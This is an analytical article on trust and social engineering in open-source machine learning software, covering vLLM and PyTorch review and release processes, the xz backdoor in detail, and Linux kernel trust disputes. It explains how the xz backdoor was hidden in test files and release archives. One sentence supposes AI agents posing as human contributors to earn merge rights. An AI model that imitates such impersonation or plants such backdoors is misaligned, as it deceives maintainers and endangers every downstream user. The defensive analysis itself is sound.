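# Maintainer trust and social engineering in open-source machine learning software

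## How code reaches an AI system and who is trusted on the way

Most machine learning runs on open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and change. A model's training stack (the programs that train it) and serving stack (the programs that run the trained model for users) consist largely of open-source libraries that companies, universities and volunteers develop in public. Anyone may propose a change to a library, but only its maintainers may accept one. The people who install the library seldom check those decisions. They rely on the maintainers being careful and honest, and on nobody else having access to the maintainers' accounts.

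Social engineering means getting access or approval by deceiving or pressuring people. In open source, it can be slow and polite. An attacker may send useful fixes for months, earn a good reputation and then ask for more authority, sometimes with the help of sock puppets, which are false identities that make one party look like several. The goal is often a backdoor, a hidden function that gives its author access or control.

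The easiest way to see where such a person could get in is to follow one change from proposal to release. vLLM, the most widely used open-source engine for serving language models, is a good example because *Keeping vLLM Production Quality* (Luu, 2026) describes this process in unusual detail.

### From a stranger's proposal to the main code

A code change starts with a contributor, who can be anyone, whether or not the project's maintainers know them. The contributor opens a pull request, which lets others review the proposed change before it goes into the project's main code. Reviewers see every line the contributor wants to add or remove, along with the account's name and public activity. They cannot see who operates the account or what that person intends, and a change that looks harmless by itself may be harmful in combination with code elsewhere in the project.

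Proposed changes also go through continuous integration (CI), a set of machines that automatically build and test them. In vLLM, every pull request gets light automatic checks, and the heavy tests begin once a committer (vLLM's word for a maintainer) thinks the change is ready. The full suite has 266 jobs, but a script selects only those relevant to the changed files. Partner organisations supply much of the hardware and often run it themselves, so a test result depends partly on machines that the project does not control.

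CI has to run a stranger's code to test it, so the machines that run it are a target as well as a safeguard. In vLLM, all the machines that compile the code can read from a shared store of earlier results, but only those that build the main code can write to it, which limits what a proposed change can leave behind.

A passing test shows only that the tested functions still work on the tested hardware. In May 2026 vLLM shipped version 0.20.0 with two faults that its tests had missed. One broke OpenAI's gpt-oss model on some Nvidia chips when the model ran across several of them, and the other badly slowed a DeepSeek model. Both faults were accidental, and someone who hid one deliberately could expect at least as good a chance of getting it past the tests.

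A committer then merges the change, which requires merge rights, the permission to put changes into a project's main code. Many projects also require two-person review, meaning that someone other than the author must approve a change or release. This rule gives less protection against a stranger's pull request than it seems to, because the stranger counts as one of the two people and only one trusted person has to approve the change. An older draft of SLSA, an industry specification for protecting software on its way from source code to user, required approval from two authorised representatives. Under PyTorch's governance rules, one maintainer's approval is enough for an ordinary change to PyTorch, the library that much of the field uses to build and train models.

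Existing maintainers grant merge rights to new ones. Under vLLM's *Governance Process*, a committer nominates the candidate and the other committers vote, followed by two weeks for objections. PyTorch (2026) requires candidates for its build and CI group to have landed at least six commits and to receive three net votes in favour. Both procedures judge candidates mainly by their work, which is sensible, but a patient impostor can also do that work.

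### From the main code to a running model

Most users install a release instead of using the main code directly. Releases are built by the release pipeline, a series of automated steps that turn source code into installable packages. Every second Monday, vLLM's release manager picks the recent commit with the best test results and starts a release from it. Some late fixes are added over the next few days, and each release candidate has to pass the full CI suite, a set of speed benchmarks and a check of model accuracy. The pipeline then builds seven Python packages and eleven Docker images, each of which bundles a program with everything it needs to run.

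The release manager decides based on measurements. vLLM merged 64 changes a day in June 2026, or nearly 900 in a two-week cycle, so reading each one a second time would hardly be practical.

The package also differs from the source. Much of it is compiled machine code, so a reviewer who approved the pull request cannot tell by looking at the package whether it came from the code they read. One way to check is a provenance attestation, a signed record of which source and pipeline produced the package. Another is a reproducible build, which anyone can repeat from the same source to get an identical file.

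The finished files go to a package registry, a public store of installable software, which for Python is mainly PyPI. Uploading there requires publishing rights, the permission to release new versions to users. These are separate from merge rights, the permission to accept changes to the source code. According to PyPI's *Common questions* page, an "Owner" can upload releases, add collaborators and delete the project, while a "Maintainer" can only upload. "Maintainer" usually means someone with merge rights, but a PyPI "Maintainer" may not have them, and someone who does may be unable to publish releases.

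Projects often automate publishing. A project can give its release pipeline an API token, a secret string that PyPI accepts in place of a password, or it can use PyPI's Trusted Publishers feature, which lets an outside service publish without such a token. Release scripts that PyTorch has used required access to three services (Amazon's cloud, a channel for the conda package manager, and PyPI) and included a warning that the PyPI step is irreversible.

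An attacker with only merge rights must put harmful code where the public can read it, then wait for the next release. An attacker with only publishing rights can upload a package whose contents never appeared in the public code, and users can install it at once. PyPI publishes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. A matching hash proves that the user received the same file that somebody uploaded, but not that the person was authorized to upload it.

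In the last step, an engineer runs an install command on a training cluster or a model server. The installer fetches the package and its dependencies, which are the other packages that the package needs to work. PyPI Stats lists many dependencies for vLLM, including PyTorch. Dependencies also have their own dependencies. Across 378,573 PyPI packages, *PyPitfall* (2025) found an average of 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones per package, counting a dependency again each time it recurs.

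Some teams install only exact versions they have already tested, or wait for a "cooling-off period" before installing a new release. Others install whatever is newest. vLLM's CI once did this for several libraries, and Luu recalls tests that passed on a Monday but crashed that Wednesday because FlashInfer, a library of routines for graphics chips, had released a new version. The project now specifies the exact version of every package its CI uses, including indirect dependencies.

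Once installed, the code runs with whatever access the cluster or server gives it, which may include the training data, the model and the passwords to other systems.

### Why nobody can review the weights

The server also needs a model, which reviewers can't check the way they check code. A trained model consists of weights, often billions of numbers adjusted during training. Engineers commonly download them from a model hub, a public store of trained models and datasets such as the Hugging Face Hub. A competent reader can follow code step by step, but a single weight means nothing by itself because the model's behaviour comes from all the weights acting together. A reviewer therefore can't find a backdoor by reading the weights, and comparing two versions shows only that many numbers differ.

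Reviewers fall back on testing the model's behavior. vLLM's nightly evaluation, for instance, scores a selection of models on their answers to mathematics and reasoning questions. This is a good way to catch serving software that garbles a model's output, but it would not expose a model that misbehaves only on a rare input the tests leave out.

The file that holds a model's weights is a separate risk, because some older formats can carry code that runs when a program opens the file. Hugging Face developed the safetensors format to remove that risk by storing only the numbers, but the format doesn't ensure that the model will behave safely.

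### How much rests on a few libraries

Hugging Face's *Transformers v5* (2025) announcement reported more than 3 million installs a day of Transformers, its library of model definitions. By about June 2026, pepy.tech's *transformers* page counted 149.6 million downloads in 30 days, or roughly 5 million a day. For other 30-day periods in 2026, pepy.tech's *torch* page counted 86.8 million downloads of PyTorch, its *safetensors* page 92.9 million, and its *huggingface-hub* page 256.2 million for the program that fetches models from the Hub. These counts include downloads by CI machines, which may download the same package many times a day, so they don't measure the number of people using the software.

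Dependents, the packages that need a given package, are a better measure of reach. *Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Hu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) mapped 13,486 packages related to language models on PyPI and npm, the JavaScript registry. Transformers had 1,043 direct dependents, and OpenAI's client library had 1,891. The five packages with the most dependents accounted for 37.3% of all downstream chains.

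When Hu and colleagues traced known vulnerabilities, they found an average of 142.1 affected packages at the second step of dependency, but a median of only 5. A typical flaw affects few packages, but flaws in a few hubs spread very widely and raise the average. The dependency map covers only published packages, so it leaves out the private code of the companies that train the largest models.

Far fewer people can accept changes to these libraries than can propose them. ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / pytorch / pytorch issue stats* page counted 18,146 PyTorch pull requests from 1,371 authors in a year. The Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation* page, which counts contributors much more broadly, lists 39,981 for PyTorch and 24,680 for vLLM. vLLM's *Committers* page listed 61 active committers in late November 2026. If those 61 had split June's merges equally, each would have handled about 31. Five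 of them look after CI, builds and releases, and one looks after security. PyTorch (2026) also lists five active maintainers for builds and CI.

Knowledge of the code may be spread more widely than these permissions. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) includes estimates of the "truck factor" of 24 popular projects, roughly the number of developers who would have to leave before a project was in serious trouble. TensorFlow, Google's machine learning library, had a truck factor of 149, against a median of 17. PyTorch was not in the sample. A high truck factor is much less reassuring about sabotage than about resignations and accidents, because one person with the right permission can be enough to sabotage a project.

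### Four ways the trust fails

SLSA advises its users to "trust code, not individuals", because code is static and can be analyzed, while people make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act in bad faith. This is good advice against tampering after a merge, but somebody still has to decide which code to accept, and SLSA does not claim to deal with malicious producers. The cases in later sections fall into four groups, based on how the attacker got past the people or machines that users relied on.

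An attacker can also earn trust and then betray it, using access rights they really do hold. SLSA's example is a contractor with access to the code of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, who added a change that redirected money to themself. Other examples are the attacker who became a maintainer of the xz compression software before adding a backdoor to it, and the ByteDance intern who interfered with the company's model training.

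Other attackers steal an account or credential from someone who is already trusted. The rightful holder takes no part in the attack and may not notice it for some time. Attackers used stolen publishing rights to release harmful versions of LiteLLM, which gives programs a common way to call many language models, and of PyTorch Lightning, which organises training code.

Attackers can bypass the maintainers through a dependency or a build machine. In the SolarWinds attack, according to SLSA, intruders compromised the build platform, which then inserted malicious behaviour during each build, regardless of what reviewers had approved. PyTorch has had problems with both. A harmful package took the name of one of its dependencies, and researchers got into its build machines. Similarly, anyone can upload a model to the Hugging Face Hub, and people who download it may run code that nobody has reviewed.

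A reviewer may approve a harmful change from someone without merge rights. University of Minnesota researchers tested this on the Linux kernel by sending its maintainers deliberately flawed patches. Reviewers face the same problem with AI agents that pose as human contributors, and maintainers might offer merge rights to an agent with a long enough record of useful work.

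## The xz backdoor and the contributor who earned maintainer rights

XZ Utils, a set of programs and a library for compressing files, is installed on nearly every Linux system, including the servers that train and run machine learning models. In February and March 2024, one of its two maintainers, who went by the name Jia Tan, released two versions containing a backdoor. Jia Tan had the necessary rights because Lasse Collin, the project's long-time maintainer, had granted them one at a time in return for work that was mostly good. No one has shown that the attack involved a stolen password or a break-in.

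The public record is unusually full because much of the persuasion took place on an open mailing list. Russ Cox, a researcher at Google, arranged the messages, code changes and releases chronologically in *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). Collin later reviewed Jia Tan's changes and published his notes on Tukaani, the project's website. Together, these records show fairly well what Collin knew when he made each decision and what people learned only later.

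### A lone maintainer and a helpful stranger

Collin and a small group started the project in 2005 under the name LZMA Utils, according to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024). About half a dozen people worked on it in the early years. By 2021, Collin was maintaining both the main C version and a separate Java version as an unpaid hobby.

The name Jia Tan first appeared on the project's mailing list on 29 October 2021, with a patch that added a small settings file for text editors. The GitHub account behind it, JiaT75, was nine months old. A second patch a month later fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds, and Cox found that the ones after it also looked harmless, even in retrospect. Collin merged the first of them in February 2022, when he had only the code to judge.

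In November 2021, JiaT75 had altered libarchive, another compression project, which Collin did not run, replacing a function that prints text with a less safe variant. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) includes an account that calls the change suspicious in retrospect and says nobody noticed at the time. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* leaves open whether the change had anything to do with the later attack.

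### The complaints of 2022

In April 2022 Jia Tan sent another patch. Within days someone called Jigar Kumar, a newcomer to the list, complained that Collin had not merged it, although Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis from the security company Kaspersky, counts six such messages from Kumar between late April and late June. On 19 May a second newcomer, Dennis Ens, asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version.

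Collin answered Ens the same day. He apologised for being slow, said his resources were too limited and something had to change in the long term, and mentioned that Jia Tan, who had been helping him off the list, might get a bigger role. On 7 June Kumar wrote that "progress will not happen until there is new maintainer" and that the current one had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not lost interest, but that his ability to care had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues. He also reminded the list that this was an unpaid hobby project.

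Two weeks later Ens said he was sorry about the mental health issues, then cited them as a reason for Collin to give up one of the two versions. The next day Kumar publicly asked Jia Tan why he couldn't commit the patch himself. On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was under way.

The complaints were effective partly because they were accurate. Releases were slow and patches waited a long time, as Collin had already admitted. *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects* (2024), an essay that goes through the thread message by message, treats the original maintainer's exhaustion as the first step of the attack. People on the thread kept making demands but none offered to do any work, so the only offer of help came from the attacker.

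The effect of the pressure is harder to judge. Cox writes that it worked, but Collin had raised a bigger role for Jia Tan on 19 May, before the harshest messages, and in June he said that he had been thinking about finding a co-maintainer for a long time. Kumar and Ens certainly made it unpleasant for Collin to wait, but a capable volunteer who kept contributing might well have got the same rights a few months later without their help.

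In June 2022 Collin saw one productive contributor and two irritated users. The evidence that the users were probably sock puppets came out after the attack. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs's observation that many of the email addresses appeared nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked data. Securelist adds that the addresses were named in similar ways and that all three supposed people made similar mistakes in English. Someone could have searched for the addresses in 2022, but strangers with new email addresses and clumsy grammar are common on software mailing lists.

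### One right at a time

On 28 October 2022 Jia Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, which by itself gave no special access. A month later Collin redirected bug reports from his personal address to one that reached them both, and changed the project's documentation to name two maintainers. On 30 December Jia Tan merged a batch of changes directly, the earliest proof of merge rights. The Intercept (2024) reports that the exact timing of the promotion is unclear, and that as co-maintainer Jia Tan could add code without anyone's approval.

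Collin based this step on fourteen months of patches and a good deal of work done together in private, which is more than many formal procedures require. Jia Tan would have met PyTorch's six-commit minimum for its build and CI group, but would also have needed votes from several existing maintainers, and xz had only one maintainer.

Collin kept reading the code after he began sharing its maintenance. In his notes on Tukaani, he approves most of the changes from December 2022 onwards, often with just "OK", but he also records a memory leak he fixed in one of Jia Tan's tests, a change he disliked and reverted within days, and some additions he thought useless and accepted only because Jia Tan kept insisting. He never reviewed the folder that holds GitHub's automation settings. His review of the ordinary source code was real supervision, and it gave him a detailed and mostly favourable picture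 of a colleague who made ordinary mistakes.

Jia Tan next gained the right to make releases, which mattered more. Cox lists version 5.4.2, in March 2023, as Jia Tan's first release, but Collin's notes show that he only signed the label marking the version in the repository. Collin built and signed the archive that people downloaded. Jia Tan then built the archives for 5.4.3 through 5.4.6. Collin has since checked all four and found nothing malicious, so by early 2024 Jia Tan had a run of clean releases as evidence that he could be trusted.

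The archive for 5.4.5 did bother Collin, who noticed before the release became official that it had the wrong file ownership and permission data. The obvious explanation was that Jia Tan had run the standard packaging command instead of the project's own. Jia Tan would not admit to such a simple mistake, though admitting it would have been the easiest way to end the questions. Collin compared the contents with a copy he had built himself, found no other difference and let the release go ahead.

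In March 2023 Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them fail. In June someone using a new name, Hans Jansen, proposed a speed improvement that the backdoor would later depend on. Collin reworked the code himself before Jia Tan merged it. In July Jia Tan gave a technical reason for having OSS-Fuzz build xz without the feature behind that improvement, and nobody had grounds to connect this change with Jansen's proposal until the backdoor was discovered. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) lists the July change as a step that reduced outside scrutiny, while Cox says it could have been innocent on its own.

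In January 2024 Jia Tan moved the project's web page to GitHub and so gained control of it. Collin kept sole control of the main tukaani.org site and his own code server, so after the discovery he could move everything back to machines that Jia Tan had never been able to reach.

The last transfer was still in progress when the attack failed. On 20 March 2024, Collin listed Jia Tan as second maintainer of the kernel's own xz code in *xz* (Collin, 2024), a set of patches for the Linux kernel. Cox sees no sign that Collin acted in bad faith, and points out that being able to send patches directly to the kernel would have been valuable to the attacker later.

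### The two releases

Jia Tan added the hidden backdoor files to the repository on 23 February 2024 and published version 5.6.0 the next day. The backdoor let whoever held the matching key run commands on a server without logging in. It reached the login program, OpenSSH, through changes made by Debian and several other Linux distributions. They modify OpenSSH, which does not itself depend on xz, to load a library from systemd, the software that starts and manages other programs. That library in turn loaded xz's.

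On 29 February a developer proposed a change to systemd that would have closed that route, and the systemd project merged it on 5 March. Cox reports security researcher Kevin Beaumont's suggestion that the attacker knew this was coming and hurried. Securelist notes that Jia Tan committed the malicious code at hours that did not match the account's earlier working times, and lists a rush as one of three possible explanations.

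Haste would also explain the bugs. In early March, Valgrind, a tool that checks how programs use memory, began reporting errors on Red Hat's distributions. The backdoor caused these errors. Jia Tan committed a purported fix on 8 March. The real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two files that held the attack code, saying that the originals had depended on random data from one machine and that the new versions would be easier to reproduce. Version 5.6.1 came out the same day.

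The errors then became an argument for installing 5.6.1. Late in March, Hans Jansen reappeared and asked Debian to take the new version, and within a day two more unfamiliar accounts backed the request. The Debian contributor Thorsten Glaser objected to someone other than the package's maintainer uploading such a large change. One of the two accounts replied that the named maintainer had not uploaded anything in five years and that fixing the errors should come before a policy debate. This repeated the argument made in 2022 about a different absent maintainer. Debian took 5.6.1 on 27 March.

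### Why reading the source did not reveal it

The harmful code was hidden in the project's binary test files. A compression library needs samples of valid and damaged compressed files to test how it handles them. Long before Jia Tan joined the project, xz's documentation said that many of these samples were made by hand and had no source code. A reviewer who opened one would have seen meaningless bytes, as in any damaged compressed file.

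Those files did nothing by themselves. The code that activated them was only in the archive that Jia Tan built and signed for each release, and Collin confirms in his statement on Tukaani (2024) that it never entered the public repository. Release archives normally contain some build files that the repository lacks, because packaging tools add them automatically, and Jia Tan had altered one of these. Someone could therefore have read every line of the public source without seeing the code that activated the backdoor. The obvious countermeasure is to compare release archives with the source, which is discussed with the other checks on builds.

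Review also missed a change it could have caught. In late February, Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a readable build file, which silently kept off one of xz's own protections, a sandbox that limits what the program may do. Cox thinks Collin probably overlooked it. The change's purpose remains unclear, because the sandbox has no part in the login backdoor.

### How it was found, and how far it had spread

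Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor by accident. He had seen the Valgrind errors and noticed that logins on machines running Debian's development version used a surprising amount of processor time. In his measurements, a refused login took 0.8 seconds with the new xz and 0.3 seconds without it. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that made the backdoor public on 29 March, Freund (2024) says that he first suspected Debian's package and then found that the fault lay with xz's own releases. He adds that he is not a security researcher.

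Freund had told Debian and a private list of distributors the day before. Debian's package history shows that version 5.6.1 was added late in the evening of 27 March and that the security team reverted it the following afternoon, about 17 hours later. But by the time of his message, 5.6.0 had been public for 34 days and 5.6.1 for 20, and Debian's testing branch had carried an affected version for just over three weeks.

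Nearly all the distributions that shipped the bad versions did so in pre-release or fast-moving editions:

- Debian had them in its unstable and testing branches.
- Red Hat found them in Fedora Rawhide, the development edition, and in the Fedora 40 beta.
- openSUSE distributed them too, according to Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025), a report from a company that analyses compiled software.
- Kali, Arch and Gentoo issued advisories, which Linux Compatible collected. Arch and Gentoo do not modify OpenSSH in the way the backdoor needed.

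Ubuntu was probably the next target. On 28 March, Jia Tan asked it to take 5.6.1 in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.1-1 (main) from Debian unstable (main)*, describing it as a release that only fixed bugs. Asking for a newer version was not suspicious in itself. A month earlier, Nader (2024) had asked Ubuntu for 5.6.0 in *Please sync xz-utils 5.6.0-0.2 from Debian experimental* because it decompressed files 60% faster in his tests.

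### Were the warning signs obvious?

The evidence doesn't show that Collin should have seen through the 2022 emails when he was handing over rights, though people who read them today tend to find them obviously suspicious. Honest users are often rude and impatient too, so emails like these are not a useful warning sign. Such behavior is the main complaint of *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, which quotes the thread as a typical example. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), a study of the project's development history, finds that Jia Tan's involvement in every part of the project might look unusual in retrospect but remains very hard to distinguish from that of an enthusiastic, honest contributor.

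Collin had also followed the community's standard advice to overworked maintainers, which is to find a co-maintainer and not to hold up work because they lack the time to check everything personally. Russ Allbery made this point on a Debian mailing list within hours of the disclosure, and Lucas (2024) quoted his message and agreed with it in *Validating tarballs against git repositories*.

He noticed something wrong with the 5.4.5 archive and got an evasive answer, but he did at least compare the files, and the archive was clean. This is the best candidate for a sign he should have pursued further. However, a more suspicious person would also have found nothing in the archive, and would have had only a colleague's awkwardness as evidence.

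The argument that people missed warning signs is stronger for the last five weeks. Freund observed that no test in 5.6.0 used the new "test" files. Memory errors appeared in a mature library, and the project replaced binary files to stop them. Unknown accounts then pressed Debian to hurry the upload. Anyone who knew all of this by 27 March would have had reason to examine xz closely. But Fedora's developers were dealing with the errors and Debian's with the upload requests, while Gentoo had crashes of its own that seem to have come from a genuine bug. Nobody was in a position to connect these signs until Freund traced one of them to its cause.

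Some researchers hope that software could detect attacks like the one on xz. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* divides that attack into stages, from legitimate contributions through growing control to the backdoor itself, and treats them as indicators for spotting others. *Beneath the Mask* (2025) examines whether contribution data can expose a persona like JiaT75. Indicators drawn from one attack may fit it well but still flag many volunteers who are merely enthusiastic.

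### Who was behind it

Nobody has publicly identified Jia Tan. Richard W.M. Jones, the Fedora developer whom Jia Tan had been emailing about an update, wrote on the day of the disclosure that "Jia Tan" and "Hans Jansen" were both unlikely to be real names. James (2024) quoted his message on Fedora's developer list. More than two years later, in *Half a Second*, a book about the case, Mastronardi (2026) still describes the operator as unidentified and doubts that this will change.

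Many people guess that a state was behind the backdoor. Fortune (2024) called it probably a state-sponsored operation, and the patience and technical quality of the work are consistent with that but don't prove it. The list of authors that comes with XZ Utils now refers to Jia Tan "and the team behind him", but gives no evidence for the team. Securelist set out three possibilities: a small team, one individual running several identities, or a real contributor who earned the position honestly and came under someone else's influence in early 2024. In the third case, Kumar and Ens may have been ordinary complainers. That case seems the least likely, given how the email addresses look and that Hans Jansen was laying groundwork in 2023, but Securelist rightly cautioned that its own analysis was weakly supported.

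The time zones in Jia Tan's commits attracted a lot of amateur detective work, and most of it has not held up. One theory treated a few commits stamped with eastern European time as evidence of visits to an intelligence agency. Hess (2024), in *Analysis on who is Jia Tan, and who he could work for*, objected that Collin had processed many of these commits and that the time zone was probably his. Colomar (2024), in the same discussion, then found a mistake in his own analysis and gave a similar explanation. Collin's notes list other ordinary causes, including that he and Jia Tan sometimes recorded work under each other's names by agreement. Securelist examined one internet address that Jia Tan may have used and traced it to a Singapore exit of a commercial VPN. Because a VPN hides its users' locations, the address is weak evidence of where the person was.

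### The April 2024 alert and the doubts about it

On 15 April 2024 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts widely used JavaScript projects, warned that xz might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert* (Bender Ginn and Arasaratnam) describes a series of similar emails that an OpenJS council received under different names. The senders urged OpenJS to fix unspecified "critical vulnerabilities" in a popular project and wanted to become its maintainers after contributing very little. OpenJS gave them no access. Its team saw a similar pattern at two projects hosted elsewhere and informed the projects' leaders and the US government's cybersecurity agency.

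The alert compared this closely with Jia Tan's approach. Bachmeyer (2024) disagreed in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, posted to the oss-security mailing list, where specialists discuss flaws in open-source software. Jia Tan had contributed patches for some time before seeking any authority, whereas these people asked for it at the start. To Bachmeyer, they looked like common criminals who had read about xz and lacked the patience to copy it properly. That seems the better reading of the little public evidence. The alert is good evidence that people were trying to gain maintainer rights by deceit, but it names none of the three projects and reproduces none of the emails, so it is weak evidence of another operation on the scale of xz.

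The alert's list of suspicious patterns has a related weakness. Endorsements from unknown accounts, false urgency and unreadable binary files all featured in the xz case, but a compression library normally contains unreadable test files. The alert's most original advice is that messages that make maintainers feel inadequate, or guilty about not doing enough, may be part of an attack. This closely matches Collin's situation in June 2022. The alert also concedes that its technical recommendations would not stop a persistent social engineer, and calls proper support for maintainers the main deterrent. The rules for reviewers and maintainers also cover funding and shared maintainership.

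### What has happened since

At first, people suspected Collin too. GitHub suspended his account along with Jia Tan's and restored Collin's on 2 April. In the *xz* thread, the kernel developer Kees Cook asked his colleagues to accept no code from either of them until someone understood what had happened. Debian shut down its build machines and rebuilt them in case the backdoor had reached them, and Arch Linux switched to building xz from the repository instead of the release archive.

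On 29 May 2024 Collin published clean releases with his review notes. He left the malicious test files in the repository's history because they are harmless without the missing trigger. He also promised an article on how the backdoor got in and what others could learn from it, but had not finished it when he last updated the page. According to Tukaani, Collin still runs the project mostly alone, with Sam James, a Gentoo developer, as supporting maintainer.

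Some copies of the backdoor survived the cleanup. In August 2025 Binarly reported more than 35 affected images on Docker Hub, a public image registry. Twelve were Debian's own, most dated 11 March 2024, and other people had built the rest from those. One set of eight contained OpenCV, a computer vision library, and two others were for CI machines. Binarly searched only a small part of the images based on Debian, so the true number is probably higher. Debian declined to remove its images, which it regards as "historical artifacts", according to TechRadar's *Docker could still be hosting a whole load of potentially malicious images*. The practical danger is limited because an attacker would need the backdoor's key and network access to a container running the login service, which many containers never run.

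## The Linux kernel's disputes over contributors and maintainers

Jia Tan nearly got an entry in the Linux kernel's list of maintainers. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system and controls the hardware and what other programs may do. Most large AI models are trained on servers that run it. Its developers argue mostly on public mailing lists, so their disputes over trust are easy to follow. Researchers deceived the kernel's reviewers as an experiment in 2020, the project removed a group of Russian maintainers in 2024, and it lost two maintainers in 2025 in a dispute over a programming language.

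### How trust passes up to Torvalds

Only Linus Torvalds, who started Linux in 1991, can merge changes into the kernel's main repository, and he can't read them all. About 2,000 developers contribute in a year. According to the kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, Torvalds personally chose 112 of the more than 9,500 patches (changes sent by email) in one release.

The rest of the patches reached Linus Torvalds through subsystem maintainers, each responsible for one part of the kernel, such as networking or memory management. They collect patches in their own copies of the source and ask Torvalds to pull them in when a new release cycle opens. Some of them also pull from other maintainers, though the chain is rarely longer than two or three links. Torvalds sometimes examines the patches closely, but he generally trusts the subsystem maintainers not to send him bad ones,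 and they trust the people below them.

The Linux kernel's MAINTAINERS file lists who maintains each part of the code, and contributors can use a script that reads it to find out where to send their work. A new name requires only a patch to the file, which is how Lasse Collin proposed adding Jia Tan.

Every patch also carries sign-off lines. The author adds one to certify that they have the right to submit the code under its licence, and each person who passes the patch on adds another, so the lines record its route to Torvalds. The kernel documentation's *Submitting patches* requires a "known identity" and rules out anonymous contributions. Sign-offs help people trace a bad patch afterwards, but they do little to keep out impostors because a sign-off is plain text that anyone can type under any name.

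### Keys and the people who vouch for them

When a maintainer asks Torvalds to pull in changes, he needs to know that the request is genuine, so kernel developers use PGP keys. The owner signs with the private half of the key, and anyone can check the signature with the public half. Ryabitsev explains in *Kernel Maintainer PGP guide* that a signed tag on a set of changes shows that they are identical to those on the developer's workstation. Since intruders broke into kernel.org, the project's main site, in 2011, its administrators have assumed that any server may be compromised and have relied on developers' keys instead.

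Torvalds enforces the use of known signing keys. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown describes how he refused a set of security patches from Kees Cook, a long-standing kernel developer. Torvalds thought the patches looked fine, but Cook had signed with a key that was neither his usual one nor the one in kernel.org's collection. The same check would have stopped an attacker who had stolen only Cook's email account.

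A key is only useful if it belongs to the right person, so developers vouch for each other in a "web of trust". *Getting a kernel.org account* requires an applicant's key to have signatures from at least two people who already have accounts, with extremely rare exceptions. By signing, they state that they have worked with the applicant and vouch for their identity. They aren't supposed to check government documents. They can sign after a video call if they have met the applicant before or have worked with them for some time, but they must insist on a webcam and watch for deepfakes.

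This is a strong defence against someone who pretends to be Kees Cook, but a much weaker one against someone who invents a person and then does that person's work for two years. Collin could truthfully have said that he had worked with Jia Tan. The second signature and the webcam would have been obstacles for whoever was behind the name, but an operator willing to show a face might have got past both. A kernel.org account normally requires a signed key, but an entry in MAINTAINERS does not.

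The Linux Foundation, which employs Torvalds and hosts the project, wants to replace the web of keys. Its chief executive, Jim Zemlin, called for a new system in October 2024, citing xz. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* criticizes the present system because it works only if everyone can see who has vouched for whom, which some developers would rather keep private, and because it takes a lot of manual work. Ryabitsev looks after the whole collection of keys himself.

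In the proposed system, developers would exchange digital credentials recording that they know each other, and a community such as the kernel would issue membership credentials, at most one per person. A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that they hold such a credential without revealing anything else about themselves. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, joined a session on the plan in February 2026, according to LF Decentralized Trust's *LF Member Summit 2026* (2026). The aim was to have a version ready for maintainers to review in Prague on 8 October. *Cryptographic Proofs of Personhood* (Reed, Gore and Montgomery, 2026) announced a demonstration for 7 October, intended to show that kernel.org could adopt the system. The speakers come from the organisations building the system, which would still be some way from adoption after the maintainers'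 review.

Limiting each person to one credential would have made the Jigar Kumar and Dennis Ens accounts harder to use, if they were sock puppets and Collin had asked them for credentials. It would have been less effective against Jia Tan, since a real person was presumably writing the patches and Collin would have vouched for him.

### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota set out to test whether someone could add a vulnerability to open-source software by hiding it in a patch that seemed helpful. They called such patches "hypocrite commits". A small patch can fix a minor problem while also adding the last missing piece of a vulnerability in the surrounding code.

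The researchers sent their patches to kernel maintainers under false names. They planned to wait for a maintainer to approve a patch, then point out the flaw before anyone merged it and supply a correct version. Their paper, *Open Source Insecurity*, presented the exercise as a demonstration that the approach was practical. It recommended, among other things, that projects ask contributors to promise not to introduce bugs on purpose.

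Accounts differ on the number of patches. Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes LWN, a news site that covers kernel development, as counting five from two sock-puppet accounts. One was an ordinary fix that the researchers had sent from the wrong account. Another was supposed to contain a flaw, but they had made a mistake and the patch was valid. The other three were harmful, and maintainers merged none of them. Lu counted four patches, one of them valid, in a message that Cook (2021) answered for the kernel side in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident*.

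Before the paper was due to appear, four researchers wrote to the chairs of the IEEE security conference that had accepted it. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they argued that the study had experimented on people, namely the developers. The university's ethics board had exempted the work, and the paper stayed on the programme.

The dispute became public in April 2021 because of patches that were not part of the experiment. LWN reports that Aditya Pakki, from the same university, posted a faulty patch on 6 April. One kernel developer questioned it the next day, and another rejected it the day after. On 20 April Kroah-Hartman told Pakki to stop sending patches he knew to be invalid. Soon afterwards he banned the whole university from contributing and asked for a review of everything it had previously sent. The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board,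 which kernel developers elect, said on 22 April that the recent patches appeared to have been sent in good faith.

In *An open letter to the Linux community*, the researchers apologised and defended their intentions. They stressed that maintainers had stopped the three incorrect patches during discussion and that no vulnerability had entered the code. They wrote that the 190 other patches maintainers were then reverting came from separate projects. According to Kernel Recipes' conference slides *linux trust* (2025), they withdrew the paper only hours before the IEEE was going to revoke it. The university still maintained that this was not research on human subjects, but promised ethics training for its staff.

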